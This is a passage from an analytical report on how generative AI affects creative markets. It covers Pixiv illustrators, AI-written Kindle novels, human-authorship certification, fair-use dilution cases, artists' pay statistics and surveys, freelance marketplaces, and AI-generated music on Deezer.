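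Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms limit mass uploads and give human work its own pages, so that viewers don't drift to AI pictures while searching. Pixiv had already tried a mild form of separation. In October 2022 it said it had no plans to ban AI pictures completely and would help users tell them apart (pixiv, 2022). On 31 October it announced a label and a search filter, with separate rankings to begin the next day (pixiv, *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work*, 2022). Illustrators' losses over the next five months occurred despite these measures.

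This is only weak evidence against separation, because Pixiv showed AI pictures to everyone who hadn't changed the setting. According to Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection*, Pixiv acknowledged in May 2023 that many users did not know the filter existed. Hiding AI pictures by default would be a much stronger measure. It would help human artists if viewers had been bookmarking AI pictures only because they came across them. Viewers who like AI pictures would still open the AI page, and the bookmark figures suggest that there are many such viewers. Pixiv could test the effect by hiding AI pictures by default for a random half of its users and comparing how many human pictures each half bookmarks.

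Separating AI pictures from human work also gives people who upload AI pictures a reason to lie about how they were made, since the human pages might have the larger audience. Pixiv relies mainly on uploaders to label their own pictures, backed by detection software and by users who report visible errors such as six-fingered hands. Kim and colleagues collected the labels again five months later and found few changes, but this doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because false labels can also go unchanged.

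A limit on uploads is easier to enforce, because Pixiv wouldn't need to know who had used AI. New AI illustrators posted more than 20 pictures in about 19 per cent of their months, while 99 per cent of established illustrators averaged about 12 or fewer a month. A monthly cap of 20 would therefore remove many AI pictures and affect few human artists. In May 2023 Pixiv adopted a vaguer rule against posting so much that it monopolises space (pixiv, 2023).

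Pixiv at first kept paid requests for AI work separate from requests for traditional work, but pixiv (2023) reported that customers were sending the same request to several AI users and cancelling the rest once one accepted. It banned AI work from requests that May, and from Fanbox as well. Pineda (2023), in *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content*, reported that three other Japanese sites had announced bans or restrictions within the same two days as Fanbox, all of them described as temporary. People could still post AI pictures in Pixiv's free gallery and compete for bookmarks, but they could no longer earn money from them through Fanbox or paid requests.

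## Self-published novels on Amazon

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets anyone put an e-book on sale at almost no cost, without a publisher's approval. Much of what sells there is genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, whose readers read many books and enjoy familiar plots. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested whether AI-written novels reduce what other novels earn.

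The study drew a random sample of self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out those with practically no sales. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026, and 14,419 novels had usable data. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, checked the full text of each novel passage by passage. A novel has "substantial AI text" if Pangram labelled more than 25 per cent of its passages as something other than human-written, so the group includes AI-assisted novels as well as fully generated ones.

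| Passages flagged | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures cover each novel's launch: any pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale. On average, a novel with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with none. But the share of copies sold in the sample that came from novels with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of all genre fiction sold on Amazon must be smaller, because the sample contains no novels from before 2023.

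A few novels with substantial AI text sold extremely well. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that eight such novels under one pen name brought in $1.7 million within a year, before Amazon's cut. The estimate is rough because they multiplied every unit by the book's price, but the data don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

### Did other novels earn less?

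Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels in the sample grew 38-fold, the number that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by more than half, which looks like severe dilution.

Much of this fall could have happened without AI. The sample starts empty in January 2023, so every novel in the first quarter is new, while most of those on sale three years later are old. Suppose the market stays the same, with 100 novels coming out each quarter and each earning $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. Average revenue per novel would still fall from $100 in the first quarter to about $26 in the thirteenth, when 1,300 novels would earn $34,000 in total.

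The launch figures avoid this problem because they compare the first 90 days of novels launched in 2023 with the first 90 days of novels launched in 2025. Among novels that sold at least one copy, revenue per novel still fell in six of the eight genre groups. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly stress the second result, because poorly selling AI novels can't lower that average.

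They also report that revenue fell most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. Fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least, was the only group in which novels with no AI text earned more, by 35 per cent. This pattern suggests that AI caused the fall, rather than a general slump in reading. But the comparison covers only eight groups, and a boom in demand for fantasy would produce the same result. Revenue per novel also rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, so something else was clearly affecting sales too.

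Like the stock library study, this one doesn't follow individual authors. If successful novelists started using AI, or beginners started publishing without it, the average income from novels with no AI text would fall even if no author's income did.

The evidence from sales rankings is weaker. In the genres and months with the least AI, novels with no AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places, compared with about 63 per cent where there was most AI. The number of places is fixed, so a growing group will usually take some from a shrinking one, whether or not total sales grow. The rankings also cover only novels in the sample, which in early 2023 had roughly 47 per genre, so a top 25 place then meant only that a novel was in roughly the top half.

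Novels with no AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more books were on Kindle Unlimited. This is consistent with dilution, because the service pays authors from a shared pool, much as music streaming does. But this comparison also involves only a few genres, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

### Errors in detection

By its published error rates, Pangram wrongly flags 0.04 per cent of human texts and misses 0.14 per cent of AI texts. But if a novel has 200 passages, each with a 0.04 per cent chance of a false flag, about 8 per cent of entirely human novels will have at least one and be counted as containing some AI text. Random errors would almost never push a human novel past 25 per cent AI text, so the figures for substantial AI text are much more reliable.

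AI text that detectors miss is a bigger worry. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. Some authors, like Hart, have a person remove the telltale signs of AI before publication. If a tenth of the 2025 novels in the "no AI text" group were really AI novels that earned half as much as the others, the group's average earnings would be 5 per cent too low. Part of the apparent loss to human authors would then come from misclassified books.

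### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, asked whether readers benefit from the extra books. They used a sample of 333,000 e-books, representing about 10 million e-books of all kinds that Amazon listed between 2020 and 2025. New releases rose from roughly 100,000 a month to over 300,000. They measured a book's quality by its popularity, using the number of people who had rated it, adjusted for the book's age.

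Average quality fell, but readers mostly ignore the average book. If the number of releases doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and quality stays the same, the 100th-best book is in the top 5 per cent instead of the top 10, so it is better. If quality also falls, the 100th-best book may be better or worse, depending on which change is larger. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the top 100 books per category each month were about as good as before, and the next thousand were better.

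Reimers and Waldfogel's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026) estimates the effect on consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. It finds that the lower quality of recent books would have reduced surplus by 13 per cent if the number of releases had stayed the same. With the actual increase in releases, surplus rose by about 5 per cent. The January version had estimated a long-run gain of a quarter to a half, while the revised abstract says that AI books raised surplus by 7 per cent in 2025. Estimates that change this much deserve caution. The standard model behind them also assumes that readers know about every book on offer, so someone who has to search through 300,000 new releases a month may gain less.

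The two studies are compatible. As in the stock library, buyers can benefit from a larger choice while each work sells less. The top 100 can also be as popular as before even if AI novels have taken some of the places. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had started before the AI boom were publishing more books. Their income may therefore have fallen less than their revenue per book, as with the stock artists who uploaded more pictures to earn the same money.

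The revised abstract also attributes most of the quality gap between AI and human books to weaker authors using AI more. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI would make a good author's books much worse.

### The *Shy Girl* cancellation

None of the 14,419 sampled novels came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. But Reimers and Waldfogel cite a survey of 1,229 authors in which 45 per cent said they were using AI to help with their work. Readers who care whether a novel contains AI text have little besides a short preview to judge by before they buy.

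In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early reviews were good, but that many readers later began to suspect that AI had been used. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, still published the book in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned an American edition for May 2026.

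In March 2026 The New York Times showed Hachette evidence that AI had written much of the novel. Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI* reports that the publisher cancelled the American edition the next day and withdrew the British one, which had sold about 1,800 print copies. Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* reports that Hachette said it asks authors to disclose AI use. This was evidently not enough, since the publisher acted only after the newspaper presented its evidence.

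Ballard told The New York Times that her writing was original, and pointed to a friend's editing. One critic in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) complains that Hachette gave Ballard no chance to defend herself in public. If Ballard's account is right, she could have signed a false declaration in good faith, because an author can only vouch for what she knows about her own text.

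### Certificates of human authorship

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025 so that authors could distinguish their books from AI-written ones. At first only members could use it, but the Guild has since opened it to other authors for $10 a title, normally up to ten titles a year. Readers can look up certified books in a public database.

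The author signs a licence agreement stating that the book contains no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text. She may use spelling and grammar checkers, but not tools that rewrite whole sentences. Philippe Jaenada's one sentence by ChatGPT would probably be allowed, but Hart's novels would clearly not qualify. Using AI to develop plot and characters is also against the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no AI-generated text.

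Nobody checks a book's text before the Authors Guild issues its Human Authored mark. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an outside company verifies only the author's identity, although Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* says that authors submit their work for third-party verification. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on monitoring and on reports from readers and authors.

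A false claim breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also be consumer fraud. The Guild warns that offenders could owe significant damages. It compares the arrangement to an ordinary book contract, in which the author guarantees that the work is original and the publisher takes her word for it. The comparison is fair, but *Shy Girl* shows that such a guarantee can fail.

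Enforcement is also expensive, with costs that the Guild expects could easily reach six figures. Literary Hub reports about 5,000 certified titles, which would have raised only about $50,000 even if the $10 fee had been paid for every one. The limit of ten titles a year may be more useful than the threat of a lawsuit, because it stops anyone from certifying hundreds of generated novels under one identity.

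Created by Humans uses a similar declaration to license authors' books to AI companies, which want human writing as training data, rather than to label books for readers. According to Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025), an outside service confirms the author's identity, and the author ticks a box to say that no AI was used to write the text. AI companies buy in bulk and can test what they buy, so a dishonest author may be more likely to lose a sale there than in a bookshop.

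### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear when buyers can't recognise them. His example was used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". A buyer who can't tell a good car from a lemon will pay only for a car of average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality drops and the price falls again.

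The same could happen with novels. Suppose readers value a human-written novel at $6 and an AI-written one at $2, and a human author needs $4 a copy to keep writing. If half the novels are human-written and readers can't tell them apart, they will pay up to $4, which is just enough. If AI novels reach 60 per cent of the market, readers will pay only $3.60. The human authors leave, and the price drops to $2, even though readers would have paid $6 for a novel they knew was human-written.

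A trustworthy label would solve this problem, but one that nobody checks may not. In the example, lying about an AI novel brings in an extra $4 a copy, or $2,000 on 500 copies. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the chance is 20 per cent, it has to exceed $10,000. If lying pays, sellers of AI novels will use the label too. Readers will then learn to ignore it, and honest authors will gain nothing by using it.

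Sales on Amazon don't look like a full collapse of this kind, since novels with no AI text still make up 73 per cent of the best-selling 5 per cent in the sample. The example also assumes that readers would pay more for human work, which is a question for experiments. Readers can follow authors they like and read reviews, but reputation may protect human authors less well than it protects honest car dealers. The buyer of a bad car soon finds out, whereas a reader who enjoys an AI novel may never learn how the author made it. Reviews can warn readers about a dull plot, but they are a poor guide to who wrote the book.

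### Dilution in the courts

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, the fourth of which is how the copying affects the market for the original work. The usual worry is that people will buy a copy instead of the original. Under the newer theory of market dilution, a company that trains a model on romance novels may harm their authors even if the model never reproduces a line, because the model helps produce large numbers of competing romances.

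The theory became prominent through *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of dilution. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reports that he added that training on copyrighted works would probably be illegal in most cases because of dilution. This comment was not part of the decision and doesn't bind other courts.

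Chhabria wanted to know whether AI books compete with human ones, how much they reduce sales and whether the effect will grow. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study addresses these questions directly, but not whether copying the authors' books caused the surge in AI books, which a court would also need to know. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances just as well, the authors would face the same competition without any infringement.

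The study offers some evidence of a connection. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45 per cent of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 38 per cent in the top 50 with none. But best-selling human authors evidently use many of these phrases too, and the overlap doesn't show that a model copied any particular book.

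Legal opinion on the dilution theory is divided. The US Copyright Office has endorsed it, though it conceded that this was "uncharted territory", according to *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article that calls the theory unconstitutional. A court hearing a similar case against Anthropic rejected the theory, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sided with OpenAI in another set of cases and called the theory "deeply flawed". The department argued that training a model and selling what it produces are separate uses, and that a new book in the same genre doesn't cause the kind of harm that copyright covers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026).

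Later that month a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that Ross's training was not. But Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a directly competing product, which is very different from a general flood of novels. The next decision may come from Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing music publishers' claims that Anthropic trained its models on their lyrics. She heard arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a further hearing nine days later, she complained that she still couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of AI output were at issue.

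## Artists' jobs and pay: statistics and surveys

Government statistics give a fuller picture of an artist's yearly earnings than sales records from a stock library, an art site or a bookshop, which cover only part of her work. In the United States, these statistics show no clear loss of pay among the artists whose occupations are most exposed to AI. Yet in a recent survey of visual artists, most of them American, 54 per cent said that AI had reduced their income. Both results may be right, because an official average can hide losses among a minority, and a survey about AI tends to attract people whom AI has hurt.

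### Exposed occupations in the official figures

In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis divides American artists by their exposure to AI. He uses an index, published in 2024, that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly perform or assist with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators about 0.54, actors 0.18, and dancers 0.04. A high score doesn't mean that AI is doing the work, because the index doesn't measure whether artists use it.

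US Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data up to 2024 show no clear sign that AI cut artists' pay. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the earnings of composers and animators, whose work is more exposed to AI, did not fall behind those of actors and dancers. The estimated difference was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for jobs are less clear. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds that employment grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

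The pandemic may explain part of the difference in employment. The least exposed artists are mostly stage performers, who lost their work when theatres closed. If dancers and actors were still returning to the stage in 2023, employment among composers and animators would look weak by comparison even if AI had no effect on it.

The Bureau's wage data also leave out the self-employed, and many artists are freelancers. Makridis therefore prefers the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes them. In that survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and the gain shrank somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly from 2022 onwards and stayed high.

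More hours without lasting extra income could mean lower hourly pay. For example, an animator who works 5 per cent more and earns 2 per cent more is paid about 3 per cent less per hour. But ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of 2022, so it can hardly have caused most of that year's rise in hours. In an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, Makridis called the earnings estimates "somewhat positive", with large standard errors, and warned that the effects may change as AI develops.

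### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a fifth of artists lose 10 per cent of their income and the rest gain 1 per cent. If they all earned the same before, the average falls by only 1.2 per cent:

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2

A study with a margin of error of 3 percentage points could not detect this change, even though one artist in five has lost more than a month's pay.

The loss is even harder to see in average earnings if it falls on artists who earned little. Suppose a hundred artists earn $4 million between them, and the twenty who lose income earned $20,000 each. If those twenty lose $40,000 in total and the other eighty gain $36,000 on their $3.6 million, average earnings fall by 0.1 per cent.

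Second jobs also hide losses. The American Community Survey classifies people by the job in which they worked the most hours in the past week, but records their earnings from all jobs over the past year. An illustrator who makes up for lost commissions with shifts in a café may report the same income as before. If she works more hours at the café than as an illustrator, the survey no longer counts her as an illustrator.

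The Daily Cartoonist (2025) summarised a report on the state of illustration, which found that more illustrators were supplementing their income with jobs outside the field. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for others. The full-time median could rise without anyone earning more if low earners switch to part-time work. For example, if five full-time illustrators earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, the median is $40,000. If the lowest earner goes part-time, the median of the remaining four is $45,000.

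Households can also absorb lost income. In CREAATIF, a report on creative work in Britain, 28 per cent of freelancers said they could not stay in the sector without support from a partner with a steady income. AI did not cause this dependence, but because of it some artists could lose a lot of work and still call themselves artists.

### What visual artists report

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They recruited 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Anyone who had ever earned money from visual art could take part, but for three-quarters of the participants it was their main source of income.

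Sixty-one per cent reported disruption to their employment or business. Ninety per cent said that AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 per cent reported a lower income, and 43 per cent said their income had not changed. The answers about opportunities probably reflect fears about the market as well as losses, so the income figure is the better guide to displacement. It doesn't show how much anyone lost, though, and artists had to judge for themselves whether the cause was AI or something else, such as a client's smaller advertising budget.

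About a third of the artists said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, about a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and the rest said neither. The pressure to use AI came mostly from employers. One artist recalled a boss who said that employees who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI, even though every department that tried it had found it worse at some things. Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged AI because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation. A third of all respondents said deadlines had become shorter.

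Most of the artists refuse to use generative AI, and 85 per cent never use it in their work. Some tried early image generators but stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned that companies had trained the generators on artists' work without permission. One illustrator avoids updating Photoshop and keeps turning off its new features. Another has stopped using Adobe's software, and a third looks for clients who want work made without AI.

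Artists who can choose their clients can refuse AI more easily. Only 12 per cent of respondents belonged to a labour organisation, so few could rely on a union contract to protect them. Even artists who never use an image generator may receive an AI picture from a client as the starting point for a commission. They may also be suspected of using AI, and one artist now records the making of most pieces in case someone claims that AI made them.

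Jiang and colleagues warn that their survey may have attracted artists with strong negative views because they presented it as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. It probably did, since 99 per cent of respondents disliked generative AI. In addition, 85 per cent never use AI, whereas about one artist in four uses it frequently in the Gallup survey data that Makridis used. Gallup's "artists" include other occupations, such as musicians, but the sample in Jiang and colleagues' survey still looks unusual.

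A survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, found nearly the opposite. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that 85.6 per cent of working creatives were positive about AI on balance, though 46.2 per cent of American professionals were likely to call it a threat to their profession. Neither survey can safely be generalised to all artists. But about 200 verified professionals told Jiang and colleagues that AI had reduced their income, which is strong evidence that such losses exist, though it doesn't show how common they are.

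### The photographers' association

Professional bodies know how many members they have, so they can at least tell how many did not answer a survey. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a January survey by Britain's Association of Photographers. About 600 of its roughly 3,000 members responded, and 58 per cent of them said they had lost work to AI.

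The 58 per cent of respondents who reported losing work amount to about 348 photographers. The true share across the association could range from 12 per cent, if none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost work, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the 58 per cent is weak evidence about the members who didn't reply.

The respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year. This is compatible with the losses, because a photographer can lose a catalogue shoot to AI and still earn more from weddings or by charging other clients more. The association's members are also the photographers still in business, since anyone who gave up last year has probably stopped paying the subscription.

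PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that the share of photographers who had lost work was also 58 per cent in 2025, while the average reported loss more than doubled. Losses may therefore have grown among the same kinds of photographer without spreading to others. However, a few very large losses could also have raised the average, and different photographers may have answered each year.

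Newer figures on illustrators may soon be available. In *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators asks illustrators across Britain how AI has affected them. It sensibly invites replies from those it has not affected, but also says it will use the answers for campaigning, which gives illustrators with a grievance more reason to reply.

### Freelance marketplaces

Websites such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, are another source of data besides official statistics and surveys. They record actual jobs and payments. Demand on these sites can change quickly because clients hire again for each project. In an article for Brookings, two economists who study Upwork argue that conventional employment statistics may miss the early effects of AI.

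*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 81,000 workers on one freelancing site from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares those who offered design, image editing and art with those in less affected occupations. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, the first group had 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less. That is roughly $10 a month for a typical freelancer on the site, who made about $200 a month there. Freelancers with the best records were no safer than the rest, and may have lost more.

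*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), looks at clients' demand and finds a much larger fall. Job posts for image creation dropped by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

The two results may be consistent if many freelancers left. For example, if 100 freelancers share 100 posts, and then 17 posts disappear and 15 freelancers leave, the other 85 have only about 2 per cent fewer posts each. Hui and colleagues could collect data only on freelancers with active profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing. The same gap makes the losses on Pixiv hard to measure.

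*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Jing Liu and colleagues found no harm to image work on Upwork in 2023. Their study grouped jobs by the skills clients asked for, while Hui and colleagues grouped freelancers by occupation. Such choices can matter a lot when the effect is small.

Companies' spending suggests a steeper decline since then. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) analysed companies that were customers of the payments company Ramp and had bought work through Upwork, Fiverr or similar sites in early 2022. The share of their spending that went to these sites fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the companies that had used the sites in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

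Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Stevens selected companies because they had been buying, and a company that needed a logo in 2022 doesn't need another in 2025. The data begin in the third quarter of 2021, so they can't show how quickly buyers used to drop out in the years before ChatGPT. The figures also cover all kinds of freelance work, including programming, and don't separate out artists.

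The newest results come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, published in November. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in good news about AI and freelancing. They report each category's share of all job posts on Upwork. From the 2026 shares and the changes since 2025, one can also work out how large each change was relative to the category:

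| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

Illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 percentage points, but for illustration this was a tenth of its share. Art and illustration made up 5.9 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, over five times its share of Upwork posts. This is consistent with people generating pictures they once paid for, though most of these users presumably would never have hired an illustrator.

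A category's share of job posts can also make demand look healthier than it is. Chin and colleagues write that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so the whole marketplace was shrinking. A category that kept the same share in those years therefore had fewer posts.

Video and animation gained share, even though animators have one of the highest AI exposure scores in Makridis's study. Either AI is bringing animators work, or the score is a poor predictor of who loses work. A lack of alternatives to hiring someone is unlikely to explain the gain, because video generators were widely available by 2026.

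Many freelancers both use AI and lose work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI tools, seven said AI was replacing human work, and six were in both groups. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. Such freelancers may adopt AI only to keep up, so high adoption is not good evidence that artists are benefiting.

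### The first rung of the ladder

Beginners are probably the most vulnerable, because they depend on small, low-stakes jobs. Vu and Laghaei warn that demand for such work may fall. This is a reasonable inference from the tasks AI can do, but they did not measure any loss. Their employment figures come from Canada's 2021 census, which predates the current image generators.

Freelance data partly support the warning. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell most for short-term jobs in fields such as writing and translation, where AI can replace the worker. In fields where AI assists the worker, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. Stevens also cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment fell sharply for early-career workers in occupations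 highly exposed to AI but stayed broadly stable for experienced ones. Neither study is specifically about artists, but both suggest that averages across all ages would miss much of the harm.

AI may also bring in more beginners to compete for the jobs that remain. Adobe estimates that about 12 million Americans are training for creative work, roughly three times the number of current creative professionals and students on creative courses. Three-quarters of those training rate AI as very or extremely important to their future career. If even a small share of them succeed, a new illustrator may lose her first commissions to other newcomers who use AI image generators.

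Entry-level losses hardly show up in surveys of professionals, because someone who never gets a commission has no art income to lose and no portfolio to show Jiang and colleagues.

### Reallocated tasks or hidden losses

Makridis thinks AI has so far mainly changed artists' daily tasks. Artists in the Gallup data are more likely than other workers to use AI to generate ideas, and they also use it to automate small tasks. If a designer makes rough sketches faster and spends the saved time on the final picture, her job changes but her pay need not fall.

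Some marketplace studies had similar findings. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that the remaining jobs in fields that AI can automate were more complex and better paid. Chin and colleagues found that budgets for fixed-price projects involving AI were 52 per cent higher than for other projects of the same type. But posted hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 per cent more hours. So clients seem to be buying larger projects without paying much more for an hour of work. Also, if AI takes the lowest-paid jobs, average pay rises even when no freelancer gets a better offer.

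Adobe also argues that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing it. It counted about 10,500 American job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8 per cent. But the first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble and the second from Revelio Labs, so the change of source could easily explain the whole rise. Postings also don't show how many people were hired. In the same research, several creatives described being replaced in some of their work, saying they did less social media work because clients now generated it themselves.

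Makridis also notes that painting survived photography and music survived the MP3. This is good evidence that art forms adapt, but it is less comforting for individual artists, since a portrait painter who lost his clients to a photographer in the 1840s did not benefit from the later success of Impressionism.

The case for hidden losses is that official statistics are worst at tracking the artists most at risk. These artists are often self-employed, have second jobs, and can leave the occupation without ever being unemployed. The losses may also come late, because clients need time to try the tools and let contracts run out. Makridis's figures on earnings and employment end in 2024, while illustration's share of Upwork jobs was still falling in 2026.

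Reallocation seems the more likely explanation so far for salaried artists. Hidden losses are more plausible for freelance illustrators and beginners who depend on small commissions, because studies of actual jobs found less work even before the generators improved. Nobody has yet measured these losses across a whole country.

Tax records could settle much of this if researchers followed the same people over several years and separated their income from art from their other earnings. For example, researchers could follow everyone who earned money from illustration in 2021. If AI has only rearranged these illustrators' tasks, most of them should still be earning about as much from illustration for about the same hours, and newcomers should be arriving at the usual rate. If the losses are hidden, their income from art will have fallen while wages from other jobs made up the difference, and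 fewer people will be reporting income from illustration for the first time. Researchers could also survey a random sample of people from the same records about AI, which would avoid relying on volunteers.

Self-employed Americans already enter a code for their type of business on their tax returns. A single code covers independent artists, writers and performers, so the records would have to be linked to a survey or to marketplace data to tell an illustrator from a dancer. Tax records also don't include working hours, so the survey would have to collect those.

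## Generated songs on streaming services

Streaming services divide a fixed sum by plays, so large numbers of generated songs can reduce a singer's pay even if she keeps all her listeners. The French service Deezer regularly publishes figures on such songs. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. But these tracks drew only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and up to 85 per cent of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent.

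### Growth in uploads

Deezer has counted generated tracks since January 2025, when it began using its own detection software. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) traces their share of daily uploads from about 10 per cent that month to 18 per cent in April, 34 per cent in November and 44 per cent in April 2026. For some dates there are also daily counts, from Euronews' *French streamer Deezer reveals that 28 per cent of music uploaded* (2025) and We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). The last column here follows from the other two:

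| | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% at peak | 90,000 |

Generated uploads grew ninefold while other uploads stayed roughly level, so there is no sign here of the crowding out that happened in the stock image library and on Pixiv. But the other uploads include AI-assisted songs and any generated songs that the software missed, so purely human uploads may have fallen somewhat. Uploading a finished song also costs little, so musicians may keep doing it long after it stops paying.

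Deezer's count of generated tracks has grown faster than the daily uploads it reports would explain. It counted 13.4 million in 2025 and more than 42 million by August 2026, which implies about 118,000 a day in between. Perhaps it also scanned older uploads.

### What the fraud consists of

In the usual streaming fraud scheme, according to The Next Web, someone generates thousands of songs, uploads them in bulk and pays for bots to play them. One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million version. At 0.4 cents a play, a common estimate of what Spotify pays, that would take 2 billion plays. That many plays of one unknown song would be obvious, but 10,000 plays each of 200,000 songs might not be, and a generator can produce that many songs.

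Most streaming fraud apparently still uses music that isn't AI-generated. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of all plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If generated tracks drew 2 per cent of plays that year and 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, they accounted for about a fifth of the fraud (1.7 of the 8 percentage points). Deezer (2023) estimated that about 7 per cent of plays were already fraudulent in 2022, before Suno and its rival Udio launched. The generators seem to have changed what fraudsters upload more than how much they try to take, though both fraud rates include only the fraud that Deezer detected.

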